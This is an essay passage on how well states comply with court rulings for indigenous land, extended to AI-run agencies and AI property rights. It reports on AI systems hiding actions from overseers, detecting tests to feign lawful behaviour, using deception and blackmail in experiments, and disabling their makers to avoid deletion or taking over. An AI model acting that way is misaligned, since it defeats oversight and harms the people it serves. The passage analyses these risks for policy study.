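| Inter-American Court, indigenous and tribal land | 14 judgments since 2001 | Only Nicaragua had fully complied | Vivas-Barrera and colleagues |
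| Inter-American Commission | 156 reports | 8.3% | The Commission |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nearly 19,000 judgments, 1999–2017 | 47% | Parente |
| African Court | All judgments, to 2020 | 7% (disputed) | Mongabay |

The 13% and 47% figures for the same court differ because they are counted in different units. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights (2023) keeps a case open until the state has carried out every order in the judgment, and a typical judgment contains about seven. The European Court's 47% counts whole judgments, many of them on easier matters such as the length of detention before trial.

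States comply with some kinds of order much more readily than others. *The Price of Justice* cites a study in which they paid compensation in 55% of instances but carried out only 14% of orders to hold offenders accountable. Richer countries did not consistently comply more. Parente found that the richest countries under the Inter-American Court had fulfilled 24% of their orders and most of the poorer ones about half, although Haiti, the poorest, had fulfilled none. The low figure for the richest group is partly explained by the fact that two of its four countries had withdrawn from the human rights treaty that the Court applies. Still, low national income alone does not show that a government is too poor to comply.

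If Nicaragua's record amounts to one judgment out of 14, the rate for indigenous land is about 7%. That is lower than the 13% for all judgments, but the counts end in different years, and 14 cases are too few to show that governments resist indigenous claims more than others. Returning land is slow in any case. *Compliance with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* (Pérez-Liñán, Schenoni and colleagues, 2019) estimates that states take about eight years on average to comply even partly with an order, and 11 years to comply fully. For orders that require a state to restore something to victims, it predicts at least partial compliance within about ten years.

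These averages roughly match the 8 to 11 years that Kenya's lawyers mentioned in 2025, which is a fair reason not to conclude yet that the 2022 judgment will go unenforced. But in the same study, the chance of compliance rose for the first three years after a ruling and then declined, so a government that has done little in those years is unlikely to act faster later.

The Yakye Axa of Paraguay won a land judgment in 2005, but the government failed to buy their land from its owner. In 2012 they accepted another site 60 kilometres away. According to Mongabay, they moved there only in 2022 and still lacked a finished access road to reach clinics, schools and markets. An official could reasonably record the land as delivered, even without the road. Pérez-Liñán and García Atehortúa report that several members of the neighbouring Sawhoyamaxa community, including children, had died by 2009 because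 the state had not complied with the judgment in their case.

### Cases that leave no record

All of these figures probably overstate governments' disobedience. When an agency loses a lawsuit and hands over the land a month later, nobody has a reason to hold a contempt hearing or write a book about the case. The seven cases are well documented largely because the parties kept fighting after the ruling.

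The Inter-American system filters out easy cases in a similar way. Parente explains that before a complaint reaches the Court, the government has had the chance to deal with it in its own courts, settle, or follow the Commission's recommendations. She found 14 cases since 2001 that never went to the Court because the government had done what the Commission recommended, so they aren't counted in the Court's compliance rate.

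Other omissions make governments look better, because many peoples never get a ruling that a government could disobey. Daniel Kobei, the Ogiek leader, told Mongabay that it took 12 years to get their case to the African Court and that few people could manage such expensive litigation. Georgia hanged Corn Tassel before the Supreme Court could hear his appeal. In Brazil, miners spread across Sararé, which the lawsuit that protected the Yanomami did not cover.

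Judges can also make their rulings look more effective by ordering less, since a government can more easily obey a weaker order. Hall found that Supreme Court justices follow public opinion and the views of Congress most closely in important cases that lower courts cannot enforce themselves, where the justices have most reason to fear being ignored. Marshall's dismissal of the first Cherokee lawsuit in 1831 and Barroso's refusal to order the miners out in 2020 may both be examples, though each judge gave other reasons.

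It is unclear which of these errors is larger, so neither 13% nor 47% is a good estimate of an indigenous people's chances after winning in court. Comparisons within a single dispute are more reliable. For example, the missing cases cannot explain why mining in the same Yanomami territory grew under Bolsonaro and shrank under Lula.

### What an unenforced ruling is still worth

Rosenberg found little evidence in the United States that rulings help indirectly, by inspiring a movement or strengthening its position in negotiations. Lawyers often say that a ruling can help in these ways even if nobody enforces it, and Rosenberg originally meant to argue this himself. He now suspects that lawyers use the claim to excuse victories that changed nothing. He adds that lawsuits use up money that a movement could have spent on politics.

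The Sawhoyamaxa are a fairly good counterexample. Unlike the Yakye Axa, they refused to take other land. In 2013 they reoccupied their own, citing the Court's judgment as justification, and the next year Paraguay's Senate voted to expropriate 14,404 hectares for them. But officials still had not fully enforced the expropriation years later, and there were violent clashes with settlers.

The Garífuna, an Afro-Indigenous people in Honduras, have also gone back to land that the Inter-American Court ordered the state to return in 2015. *Garifuna Territorial Reparation* (Promise Institute for Human Rights, 2025) includes a photograph of a sign they put up there to demand compliance with the judgment. Such publicity is dangerous for people without protection, and Mongabay reports that threats and violence against the Garífuna have increased.

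A ruling does not always improve the winners' bargaining position. In the 1970s federal officials warned the Washington tribes that if they did not settle for a smaller share, illegal fishing would leave them with even less. The tribes could refuse partly because Boldt's order was still in force. In 2004 New Zealand's Parliament passed an Act that cancelled the 2003 ruling. Anger over the Act helped to create a political party, which then got it repealed. In that case the lawsuit strengthened political organising.

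A precedent can take a long time to prove useful. The Supreme Court used *Worcester* to protect the Navajo in 1959, 127 years after deciding it. The wait was much shorter in Brazil. Barroso's order to protect the Yanomami was already in force when Lula took office, so his government sent in the police without needing another lawsuit.

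## When the officials who carry out rulings are AI systems

In all seven cases, people carried out the rulings or failed to. A Georgia judge could have accepted the mandate, and Washington's patrol officers could have cited more fishermen. Governments are now giving some official work to AI systems. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues say they think the US government is preparing to automate large parts of its bureaucracy. A court may one day have to enforce a ruling in favor of humans against an AI-run institution, meaning a government body or company in which AI systems make and carry out most decisions, whoever is formally in charge.

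### Returning a family's home

Suppose the national agency that keeps the register of land titles cancels a family's title and gives their house to a company, which changes the locks. A human judge rules that the agency broke the law and orders it to restore the title and return the house.

What happens next depends on how the agency uses AI. Its systems might only advise human officials, or they might do the work themselves under a human director who can instruct them and switch them off. Or the director might still hold the office and sign the documents, but no longer understand the systems well enough to redirect them.

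| Step | AI only advises | AI acts under human command | No human effectively commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the order | Lawyers tell the registrar | Lawyers tell the director | The AI systems read it, and perhaps no person does |
| Restoring the title | The registrar does it | The AI systems do it when the director tells them to | The AI systems do it if their design leads them to |
| Contempt | The judge questions the registrar and the director | The judge questions the director | The judge questions a director who cannot change the result |
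| Fines | Officials or the agency pay | The director or the agency pays | The agency pays |
| Arrest | Marshals arrest whoever refuses | Marshals arrest the director | Marshals can arrest the director, to no effect |
| Someone else restores the title | Another clerk | Anyone with access to the register | Nobody, unless a person has kept access |
| Removing the company from the house | Human police | Police or machines that answer to the executive | Machines that may answer to nobody |

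If AI only advises, the family is in roughly the same position as the peoples who won the seven cases. The judge can find out who refused and put pressure on that person. But if the registrar asks an AI system what the order requires and it answers that the order is ambiguous, the registrar has an excuse to wait.

When AI systems do the work under human command, the director needs hardly anyone else's help to carry out a ruling, and one who is willing could restore the title within minutes. In Washington State, by contrast, Judge Boldt's orders also depended on patrol officers, county prosecutors and state judges.

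Courts would find it harder to make an unwilling director comply if AI systems did most of the agency's work. David Noll's milder measures, such as fining officials personally or reporting lawyers to the body that licenses them, work on people with savings and careers, and such an agency would employ few people. The director wouldn't need a clerk's help to obstruct the ruling, so no clerk could refuse. A judge could still order an arrest, but marshals would have to be willing to make it.

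If no human effectively commands the systems, arresting the director is pointless. Civil contempt works because the prisoner can get out by obeying, and this director cannot obey. Fines are more practical. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, suggests giving AI agents a legal form like that of a Spanish investment fund, which is not a legal person but has its own assets and can be fined in its own name. A court could then take money the agency had set aside for computing power. That might compensate the family, but it would restore the title only if the systems changed their behaviour to avoid losing money.

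The judge could also have someone else restore the title at the agency's expense. This would work well as long as a person still had access to the register. To keep its courts effective, a country could give that access to a human registrar outside the agency, which would cost very little.

### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Governments could avoid the worst of these arrangements by keeping humans in charge, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that they will. It argues that humans could lose control of society without a sudden AI takeover, as AI systems replace people in one role after another.

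Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. A state that depended on skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that depended on a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. Elections also make governments responsive, but Kulveit and colleagues think governments' need for citizens may matter even more. They point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources. These governments depend less on taxing their people and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, so they can ignore most other citizens. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

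Relying on human officials also limits how a government can use force. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their police, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government. AI police would remove this check simply by following orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to appeal to governments, because AI officials they control would not build up their own power or defy a superior out of conviction.

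Without this dependence, the family would find it harder to get the ruling enforced. The government would lose little by ignoring them, since it would not need their work or taxes, and there would be no human police officers who might refuse to keep them out of their house. Protest would also help less if AI surveillance let the government stop it early.

Some of the peoples in the seven cases already lived in states that did not need them. Georgia wanted the Cherokee's land but had little use for the Cherokee themselves. Botswana could do without the work of a few hundred San. Washington State did not need the tribes' fishing either, but the tribes still got about half the salmon because they could use courts and a Coast Guard that the United States maintained for everyone. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a state that needed nobody would have less reason to maintain such institutions,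 and small groups could no longer rely on them.

Institutions may outlast the needs that produced them by longer than the argument implies. Norway, for example, was a democracy before it found oil and is still one. But its judges and police officers are people who live among the citizens they serve, so it is weak evidence about a state that has replaced such officials with AI systems.

Officials' freedom to refuse orders has not always helped the peoples who won in court. In Washington State, patrol officers used it to ignore illegal fishing, and President Jackson doubted that the militia would march to protect the Cherokee. An ideal official would refuse illegal orders and carry out lawful ones, including court orders.

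### The case for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building law-following AI agents, which would serve their principal, the person or body they act for, only within the law. These agents would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", which has a reason to obey the law only when breaking it could get its principal into trouble.

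O'Keefe and colleagues base the proposal partly on agency law, the rules for people who act on behalf of others. A human agent must generally follow the principal's lawful instructions but has no duty to follow unlawful ones. A promise to do something illegal is unenforceable, and an agent who does it is personally liable even if the principal ordered it. These rules assume that the agent has legal duties of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore give AI agents legal duties, without the full rights of a legal person, and require designers to build agents that fulfil those duties. They note that the law already expects something similar of soldiers, who must disobey some unlawful orders, and of company directors, who breach their duties if they deliberately make the company break the law.

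A law-following AI system at the land agency would restore the family's title when it received the court order. If the director told it to wait, or to transfer the house to a second company so that the order no longer applied, it would refuse. The family would not need marshals to make the agency comply, though they might still need them to remove the company.

An AI henchman would treat the same order differently. A court could order the director to stop the system's illegal acts, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the system would still look for ways to help the director without exposing the director to contempt. It might also hide what it was doing so that the director could honestly deny knowing about it.

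One argument against relying on lawsuits for damages to control AI officials uses a hypothetical prison. If a human warden forges a doctor's note to cut off a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged, the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a "person" under the civil rights statute. The staff are not liable because the system deceived them, and the state may be immune. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

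O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test whether AI agents follow the law before using them in roles where they could seriously harm people. They also suggest that courts set aside official decisions made by AI henchmen. A court could then void the cancellation of the family's title, but the company would still be in the house.

### Whose reading of the law

A law-following agent must decide what the law requires. If it relies on its own reasoning, it may reach conclusions that few lawyers would accept. It could instead predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. O'Keefe and colleagues find this option more appealing but admit that it works badly for the many rules that bind the executive and rarely reach court.

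The family's case is easy because a judge has already ruled on it. But suppose the agency also took their neighbours' houses, and the neighbours did not sue. An agent that read the order literally would return only the family's house, much as Botswana's government applied its court's ruling to the 189 listed applicants but not to their relatives. An agent that predicted the next ruling would return all the houses. The choice between these methods could decide whether a ruling helps one household or a whole community, and a programmer might make that choice years before anyone sued.

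Officials can also receive conflicting orders, as Washington's fisheries director did in 1977 from a federal judge and the state supreme court. An AI system in his position would need a rule about whose order to follow. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to disregard such an interpretation.

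If judges have the last word, a single district judge might be able to change how every law-following AI system in the country behaves. One proposal is to send such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country. That would reduce the influence of one eccentric judge, though a family waiting to go home might find the panel slow.

### Compliance for show

Even if everyone agreed on what the law required, designers might not be able to build agents that reliably followed it. Hernandez Delgado thinks the proposal is legally feasible but doubts that it is technically feasible. In experiments, capable models have detected tests and adjusted their behaviour to pass them. Hernandez Delgado warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully during tests and breaks the law once supervision weakens.

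Governments run by people can also appear to comply with a ruling without carrying it out. Bolsonaro's government set up health barriers and held meetings while the miners stayed on Yanomami land. If AI systems also kept the agency's records, a judge would depend heavily on outside witnesses. A family that won its house back in court would know whether they were living in it again, but they would find it much harder to check whether the agency had stopped using a secret list of properties to seize.

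Hernandez Delgado also argues that law-following AI cannot avoid disputes about values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows its spirit has to judge what the law is for. That judgment requires moral reasoning, which the proposal was supposed to make less necessary. This seems right, but human judges face the same difficulty, and most of their rulings are still clear enough to follow.

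### When those in power change the law

Law-following AI offers little protection when a legislature overrides a court ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues would rather have AI agents follow the law than values chosen by their developers, partly because elected legislatures make laws and courts can review them. That argument is less persuasive to a small people whom the majority can always outvote. In 2025 New Zealand's Parliament cancelled the customary title that a group on the Kāpiti coast had just won in court. A law-following agency would have stopped recognising the title as soon as the amendment took effect. Humans who won a case against an AI-run institution could have their victory overturned in the same way if they had little influence left over the legislature.

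Kolt (*Superintelligence and Law*, 2026) expects AI systems to play a growing role in making law. In 2023 a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation, the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and some US federal judges have used AI to research and draft opinions. An agent that helps write the rules for its own conduct could make them lenient. Kolt's example is an agent that loosens cryptocurrency regulation to make its own online transactions easier. The land agency's systems might propose a shorter deadline for contesting a cancelled title, and a minister might approve it to reduce the backlog.

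AI systems could also write laws faster than people could learn them, or justify decisions with reasoning that no human could follow. The family might then need an AI system just to find out what rights they had.

Kolt also warns that agents that appear separate may run on the same model, because only a few companies make the leading ones. An agent that drafts a statute and another that interprets it in court might then have the same biases. In the earlier cases, rulings were carried out better when the enforcer did not answer to the losing side. But even with separate chiefs, the land agency, the court's research office and the police could make the same mistake if they all used the same model.

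### Too much enforcement

AI enforcers could also be too thorough. Kolt warns that "perfect enforcement", in which AI systems detect and punish even the smallest breach, could make civil disobedience impossible. Some of the peoples in the earlier cases gained from imperfect enforcement. The Sawhoyamaxa reoccupied their land in Paraguay, and Pitseng Gaoberekwe's family in Botswana held out against a court order about his burial. Perfect enforcement would probably have ended both protests within days.

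This thoroughness would also give great power to whoever directed the systems. Kolt mentions companies that might enforce only the laws that suit their business, and authoritarian governments that might use AI to suppress dissent. O'Keefe and colleagues add in their workshop report that people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. A law-following agency would therefore need some discretion over minor breaches, but a hostile director could use the same discretion to delay returning the house.

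### How present models treat rules

Current models know a good deal of law. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 never got above a B when researchers gave it law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 received several A+ grades in 2025. But a model that can explain a rule might still not follow it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The models are meant to follow people's instructions within limits that the company sets. If the instructions came from the director who wanted to keep the family's house, the family would depend on those limits, and on whether the model treated a court order as one of them.

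Models do not always obey such limits. Hernandez Delgado cites 2025 experiments by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In these tests, capable AI agents used deception and blackmail without being told to, and they often disobeyed explicit prohibitions.

If the land agency's systems overrode the judge's order in the same way, the court could try to have someone switch them off, but that would not restore the title.

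Kolt notes that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 did not include obeying the law among its absolute limits. Kolt would like such documents to direct models more explicitly to comply with the law, and reports that in some tests simply telling an agent to follow the relevant law improved its behaviour. That is encouraging, but a director could give the agent different instructions.

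### Whether AI officials would obey courts more reliably

AI officials may obey courts better than human officials have. Georgia's officials wanted Cherokee land for their voters, but an AI registrar has no voters and owns no farm. A law-following one would treat a judgment as binding without needing a task force to confirm it, and could act before the company had time to settle in. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following AIs to be "a bit more angelic than many humans" and so to need less policing.

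How much AI officials would help depends on where the resistance to a ruling came from. In Washington, much of it came from officers and prosecutors who would not enforce the rules, and replacing them with AI systems that followed the law might have got the tribes their fish years earlier. In Botswana, the officials who asked the San for permits were following the government's policy. An AI system loyal to that government would have applied the policy more consistently, with less chance that a sympathetic official would let someone through.

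The Brazilian case shows how AI systems loyal to the law would differ from systems loyal to the president. Law-following systems in control of the police and inspectors would have had to start protecting the Yanomami in May 2021, when Barroso issued his stronger order, whatever Bolsonaro wanted. Systems loyal to Bolsonaro could have stopped every operation at his word. Barroso found that many officials had done their best under that government, but nobody could have done so with those systems in control.

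A court might be unable to tell a system that follows the law from one that is merely loyal to the government until the government disobeyed an order. Tests before deployment could help, but Hernandez Delgado warns that a system may behave well only while someone is testing it. The family would be safer if the court could also inspect the instructions the agency gave its systems, and if the human registrar outside the agency could restore the title without using those systems.

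## Whether AI systems would have their own reasons to obey rulings for humans

A law-following AI would obey a court because its designers had built it to. If the designers failed, a family that had won its house back from an AI-run land agency would need someone else to enforce the ruling, and by then nobody might be strong enough to do so. Some writers think AI systems' own interests could lead them to obey even without an enforcer. AIs that owned property and made contracts would need stable rules for dealing with one another, so they might hesitate to damage those rules by ignoring a ruling for humans.

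### Hanson's retirement analogy

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in a 2009 essay, *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little work to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their savings. Hanson therefore thought people should worry less about whether robots share human values and more about whether robots obey the law.

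He attached the condition that the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. Humans could then live comfortably on their investments in a world they barely understood. If the robots had a separate law for humans, only the robots' goodwill would protect those investments.

### Why an AI might fear being next

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), gives a reason why AIs might keep one law for everybody. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he explains that he is thinking of future AIs with lasting goals of their own. He would let them earn wages, make contracts and own whatever a person can own. His argument then goes as follows:

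1. AIs that earn wages build up property, so they lose something if the property system collapses.
2. Property is worth having only while owners expect to keep it.
3. If some AIs took everything that humans owned, the other AIs would see that ownership no longer protected the weak, and each would have to consider whether it was next.
4. Even an AI that was safe itself would suffer, because frightened owners work and invest less, and there would be less to buy.
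5. AIs therefore leave human property alone, even if they could take it easily and no human does any useful work.

Here, "fears" means only that the AI expects a loss and acts to avoid it. The AI does not have to like humans or be afraid of them.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi grants that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason they don't take the property is that nobody else would feel that their own was safe afterwards. He cites Russia between 1918 and 1921 as a case where a government did try something similar. The Bolsheviks seized industry and requisitioned crops, and industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

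The Russian figures are little help in judging what happens when a state takes property from one group that the rest consider different. Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks took property from nearly everyone, including the people who grew the food. The collapse is good evidence that taking from everyone ruins an economy.

Assadi is also writing about wholesale theft, whereas a court ruling usually concerns one house or one fishery, so his reasoning only partly applies to rulings. An AI whose own property was recorded in the same land register might want the agency to obey the judge, but one family's loss would alarm it much less than the loss of all human property.

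### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, begin with an AI that has no rights. Under present law, an AI system is its maker's property, and the maker may delete or retrain it. A company has good reason to do so if the system pursues its own goals, since that earns the company nothing. A system that could plan would then have reason to disable the company first. Because the police and the government would side with the company, the system would have reason to disable them too.

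Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between AIs and humans, in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side permanently, because anything less would invite revenge. The numbers represent how well each side does, and they matter only in comparison with one another.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
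| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and since the payoffs are symmetrical, the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

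Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect humans to delete them. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it raised the AIs' payoff from submitting to human exploitation from zero to 1,500 and lowered the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. AIs would then do better to submit than to fight, and humans would do better to exploit them than to leave them alone.

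But this result is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AIs would still need more than 1,000 to submit. Humans would then have less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone, and the AIs would attack if left alone. The AIs would also have reason to expect humans to take the right back later, because honouring it costs humans money.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. Smaller bargains are easier to enforce. For example, humans might provide computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. Both sides gain and can trade again, while an attack would end all future trade.

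The table shows roughly how valuable that trade would have to be. A side that expects peace gains 2,000 by attacking, because it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. It does better to stay peaceful if it expects future trade to be worth more than that. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better to attack, because it will lose the trade anyway. Trade can keep a peace going, but each side also needs some reason to expect peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein think the law can supply that reason, as a set of rules that everybody knows and expects others to follow.

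The Cherokee treaties resembled a bargain that nobody can enforce. The United States made one large promise, guaranteeing the Cherokee all their remaining land, and when it stopped keeping that promise, no stronger party could force it to comply.

The model covers only AIs of moderate power, very roughly at the human level. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

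Even a weaker AI might cheat in secret. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online essay, makes a similar case for AI rights. In the comments, its author gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paper clips. If it can legally buy and manufacture them, it has little reason to steal and risk being switched off. A critic replied with the example of an AI that secretly starts a pandemic because it expects to double its wealth by doing so, despite a 40% chance of getting caught. An AI with property at stake might likewise obey the court orders that a judge could check and evade the others.

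### A legal order that leaves some people out

Colonial history is a serious problem for these arguments. European powers signed treaties with one another and traded under laws that protected their own merchants, while taking land from the peoples they colonised. Taking that land did not make the colonists' own property worthless. Georgia gave Cherokee land to white citizens by lottery, and people presumably entered because they expected the state to respect the titles they won.

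Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this objection in an online comment. He imagined a Native American who reasoned as Hanson does and told his tribe that the laws that kept the peace among Europeans would protect them too. The tribe would register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. Kokotajlo thought this advice would have been disastrous, and expects rival AIs to find some arrangement that similarly excludes humans. The Cherokee did much of what this man recommends. They signed treaties, adopted a written constitution and won in the Supreme Court.

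In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) also compares AI to the conquistadors. He warns that he is not a historian and that a few historical cases prove nothing about AI. The cases do show that people can respect property among themselves for centuries without extending that respect to outsiders.

Even Assadi's example of Alaska has an exception. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the US Supreme Court held that the government did not have to compensate a Tlingit clan for selling timber from land the clan claimed in Alaska, because Congress had never recognised the clan's title. Other Alaskans had no reason to expect the same treatment, since their titles came from the government.

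*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same objection using animals. The book is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superhuman AI could destroy humanity. People don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs, or refuse to do business with him because of it. Two AIs could likewise respect each other's property and ignore ours without contradiction.

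MIRI also imagines a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions by running across a board with options written on it. MIRI can't say when the human residents would change those laws, but is confident that they would. It thinks a world in which humans owned almost everything and AIs had almost all the ability would be just as unstable.

### Assadi's reading of colonial history

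Assadi thinks people exaggerate how much conquerors took. The British, the Mongols and the conquistadors all left some property with the people they conquered, and some royal houses in India kept their lands until 1948. He accepts that the United States took more from Native American nations than most conquerors in Europe and Asia took from the people they conquered, but doubts that this was in Americans' interest. In his account, Jackson abandoned Thomas Jefferson's policy towards these nations, partly out of racism and partly because the government lacked the police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. Other Native American nations then found American offers harder to trust, which made the later Indian wars worse.

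The loss of trust was probably real, and the war against the Seminole was very expensive. But soldiers and taxpayers bore that burden, while Georgia's lottery winners got the land. A group of AIs could face a similar temptation if it kept everything it took and shared the damage with every other AI. A lack of police is at best part of the explanation, because Jackson withdrew the federal troops who had been protecting the Cherokee.

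Jefferson's policy is not very reassuring either. Assadi explains that Jefferson wanted Indians to farm more efficiently so that they would need less land and Americans could take most of it without harming them. A human who kept a tenth of her property under a similar policy would hardly feel protected by the law.

Tasmania is the clearest case Assadi finds of conquerors gaining by taking everything. In the nineteenth century, colonists killed many of the Aboriginal people there in a short war and removed the few who were left. Assadi argues that the colonists could not have negotiated because the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. He also writes that the Aboriginal Tasmanians died out, but their descendants still live in Tasmania.

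He concludes that humans would be in most danger if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs suddenly encountered them, and safer if many different kinds of AI developed gradually and joined organisations that also included people. The Cherokee are an awkward case for this view because by 1830 they had been dealing with the United States under treaties for more than 40 years, and Georgia singled them out anyway.

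### Whether AIs could single humans out cheaply

Whether AIs would have their own reasons to obey rulings for humans depends largely on how easily they could take from humans without alarming one another. On AXRP, Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. The man probably couldn't understand Amazon's corporate structure even if somebody spent ten years explaining it, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart. Assadi thinks a large gap in ability is harmless if both parties started out in the same system of property.

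The comparison assumes part of what Assadi needs to show. Police and courts stronger than Amazon protect the ice cream seller, so he already has the outside enforcer that self-interest is supposed to replace. Alaska is a better example in this respect, because nobody could force the other 49 states to behave.

Researchers at MIRI think AIs could lose little by excluding humans because they would have better ways of trusting one another. An AI might inspect another's mind to check whether it planned to steal, or two AIs might jointly build a third to represent them both. Humans could not join in because they could not tell an honest design from a trap. Assadi replies that today's neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. If so, AIs would still have to judge one another by past behaviour, and they might distrust an AI that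 had robbed humans.

Assadi also doubts that conflict would naturally divide AIs from humans, since some AIs might side with some humans against other AIs. He thinks the surest way to unite AIs against humans is to deny AIs rights, and he cites slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres. Hanson has made a related point in reply to Kokotajlo, who had compared humans to the horses that people came to dominate. Hanson answered that horses did not build humans, and that humans did not start out as workers in a society run by horses.

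Kokotajlo responded with an imaginary island, Atlantis, which hires European workers and craftsmen from 1500 onwards but forbids its own people to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the islanders 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo finds it implausible that the islanders would still be in charge, even though the Europeans arrived gradually and on the islanders' terms. An invented example can't prove the point, but it fairly challenges anyone who thinks a gradual transition would be enough.

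The law can also make a group easy to single out. Indian nations held their land by treaty or long occupation, while most settlers held theirs by government grant, so a settler could see the state take Cherokee land without worrying about his own deed. If humans held their property under rules that applied only to humans, AIs could abolish those rules without threatening anything of their own. Humans would be safer owning ordinary shares and land under the same law as AIs, preferably through funds in which AIs had also invested. This would give less protection to rights that AIs have no use for, such as the right to vote or to clean air.

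### Whether humans would still have something to trade

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on humans having something that AIs want. They think human work could stay valuable even after AIs became better at every task, because of comparative advantage. If an AI can earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs, spending an hour maintaining its own data centre would cost it $1,000 in lost work. It therefore gains by paying a person $30 to do the maintenance, even if the person is slower and clumsier.

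Comparative advantage shows that an AI gains more from trading with a person than from ignoring them, but the AI might gain even more by taking the person's land and building another data centre there. Georgians could have kept trading with Cherokee farmers, but the state wanted the farms. Human labour would therefore protect people only if it were worth more to AIs than the land, energy and materials that people use.

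Assadi's version does not require human labour, and he expects that people may eventually live entirely on income from property. His argument therefore applies more widely, but it depends only on the AIs' fear that they could be treated the same way next.

Humans could also discourage theft by fighting back. Assadi mentions that insurgents often do a lot of damage to a much stronger enemy, though he doesn't rely on the point. The Seminole did a lot of damage to the United States, which still removed most of them.

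### Whether AIs expect to become weak themselves

An AI has reason to protect the weak if it expects to be weak one day. Filan questioned this, suggesting that AIs that still did useful work could agree to exclude only those who did none. Assadi asked him to imagine three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of ability. The A systems might be useful today, but newer ones would eventually make them obsolete, leaving them in the same position as humans, with savings and no useful work to do. They would not want to have helped set a precedent for robbing those who do no useful work.

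Filan then asked about AIs so advanced that nothing could replace them. Assadi answered that they might still need the work of weaker AIs, which might go on strike or demand higher pay if the advanced AIs robbed humans. Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors could never do. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might destroy those computers first, and that an economy would probably always need small, cheap systems for repetitive work. Both admitted that much of this was speculative.

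People's treatment of animals is some evidence against Assadi. Humans may soon live alongside AIs far more capable than themselves, but few people have stopped eating pigs to set a good example for them. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about it, while AIs will know from the start that newer AIs will follow them. He also points out that animals do not respect anyone's property or life in return. Still, Filan noted that vegetarians seem to be a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who have thought about it.

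Assadi's argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it has no rivals, because it would have nobody to fear or reassure. Researchers at MIRI consider this plausible. Assadi gave a 5–10% chance to the most likely route, a rapid burst in which AI improves its own software. He argued partly from tasks that AI systems still struggled with when he wrote at the start of 2026, such as booking flights, and many of those gaps have since narrowed.

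If there are many AIs, their expectations would probably depend on what happened to older ones. AIs that could keep upgrading themselves, or merge with their successors, would have little reason to identify with humans. But if older systems had earned money, fallen behind and kept what they owned, newer systems would have some evidence that the law protected owners who were no longer useful, and a reason to want that protection to continue.
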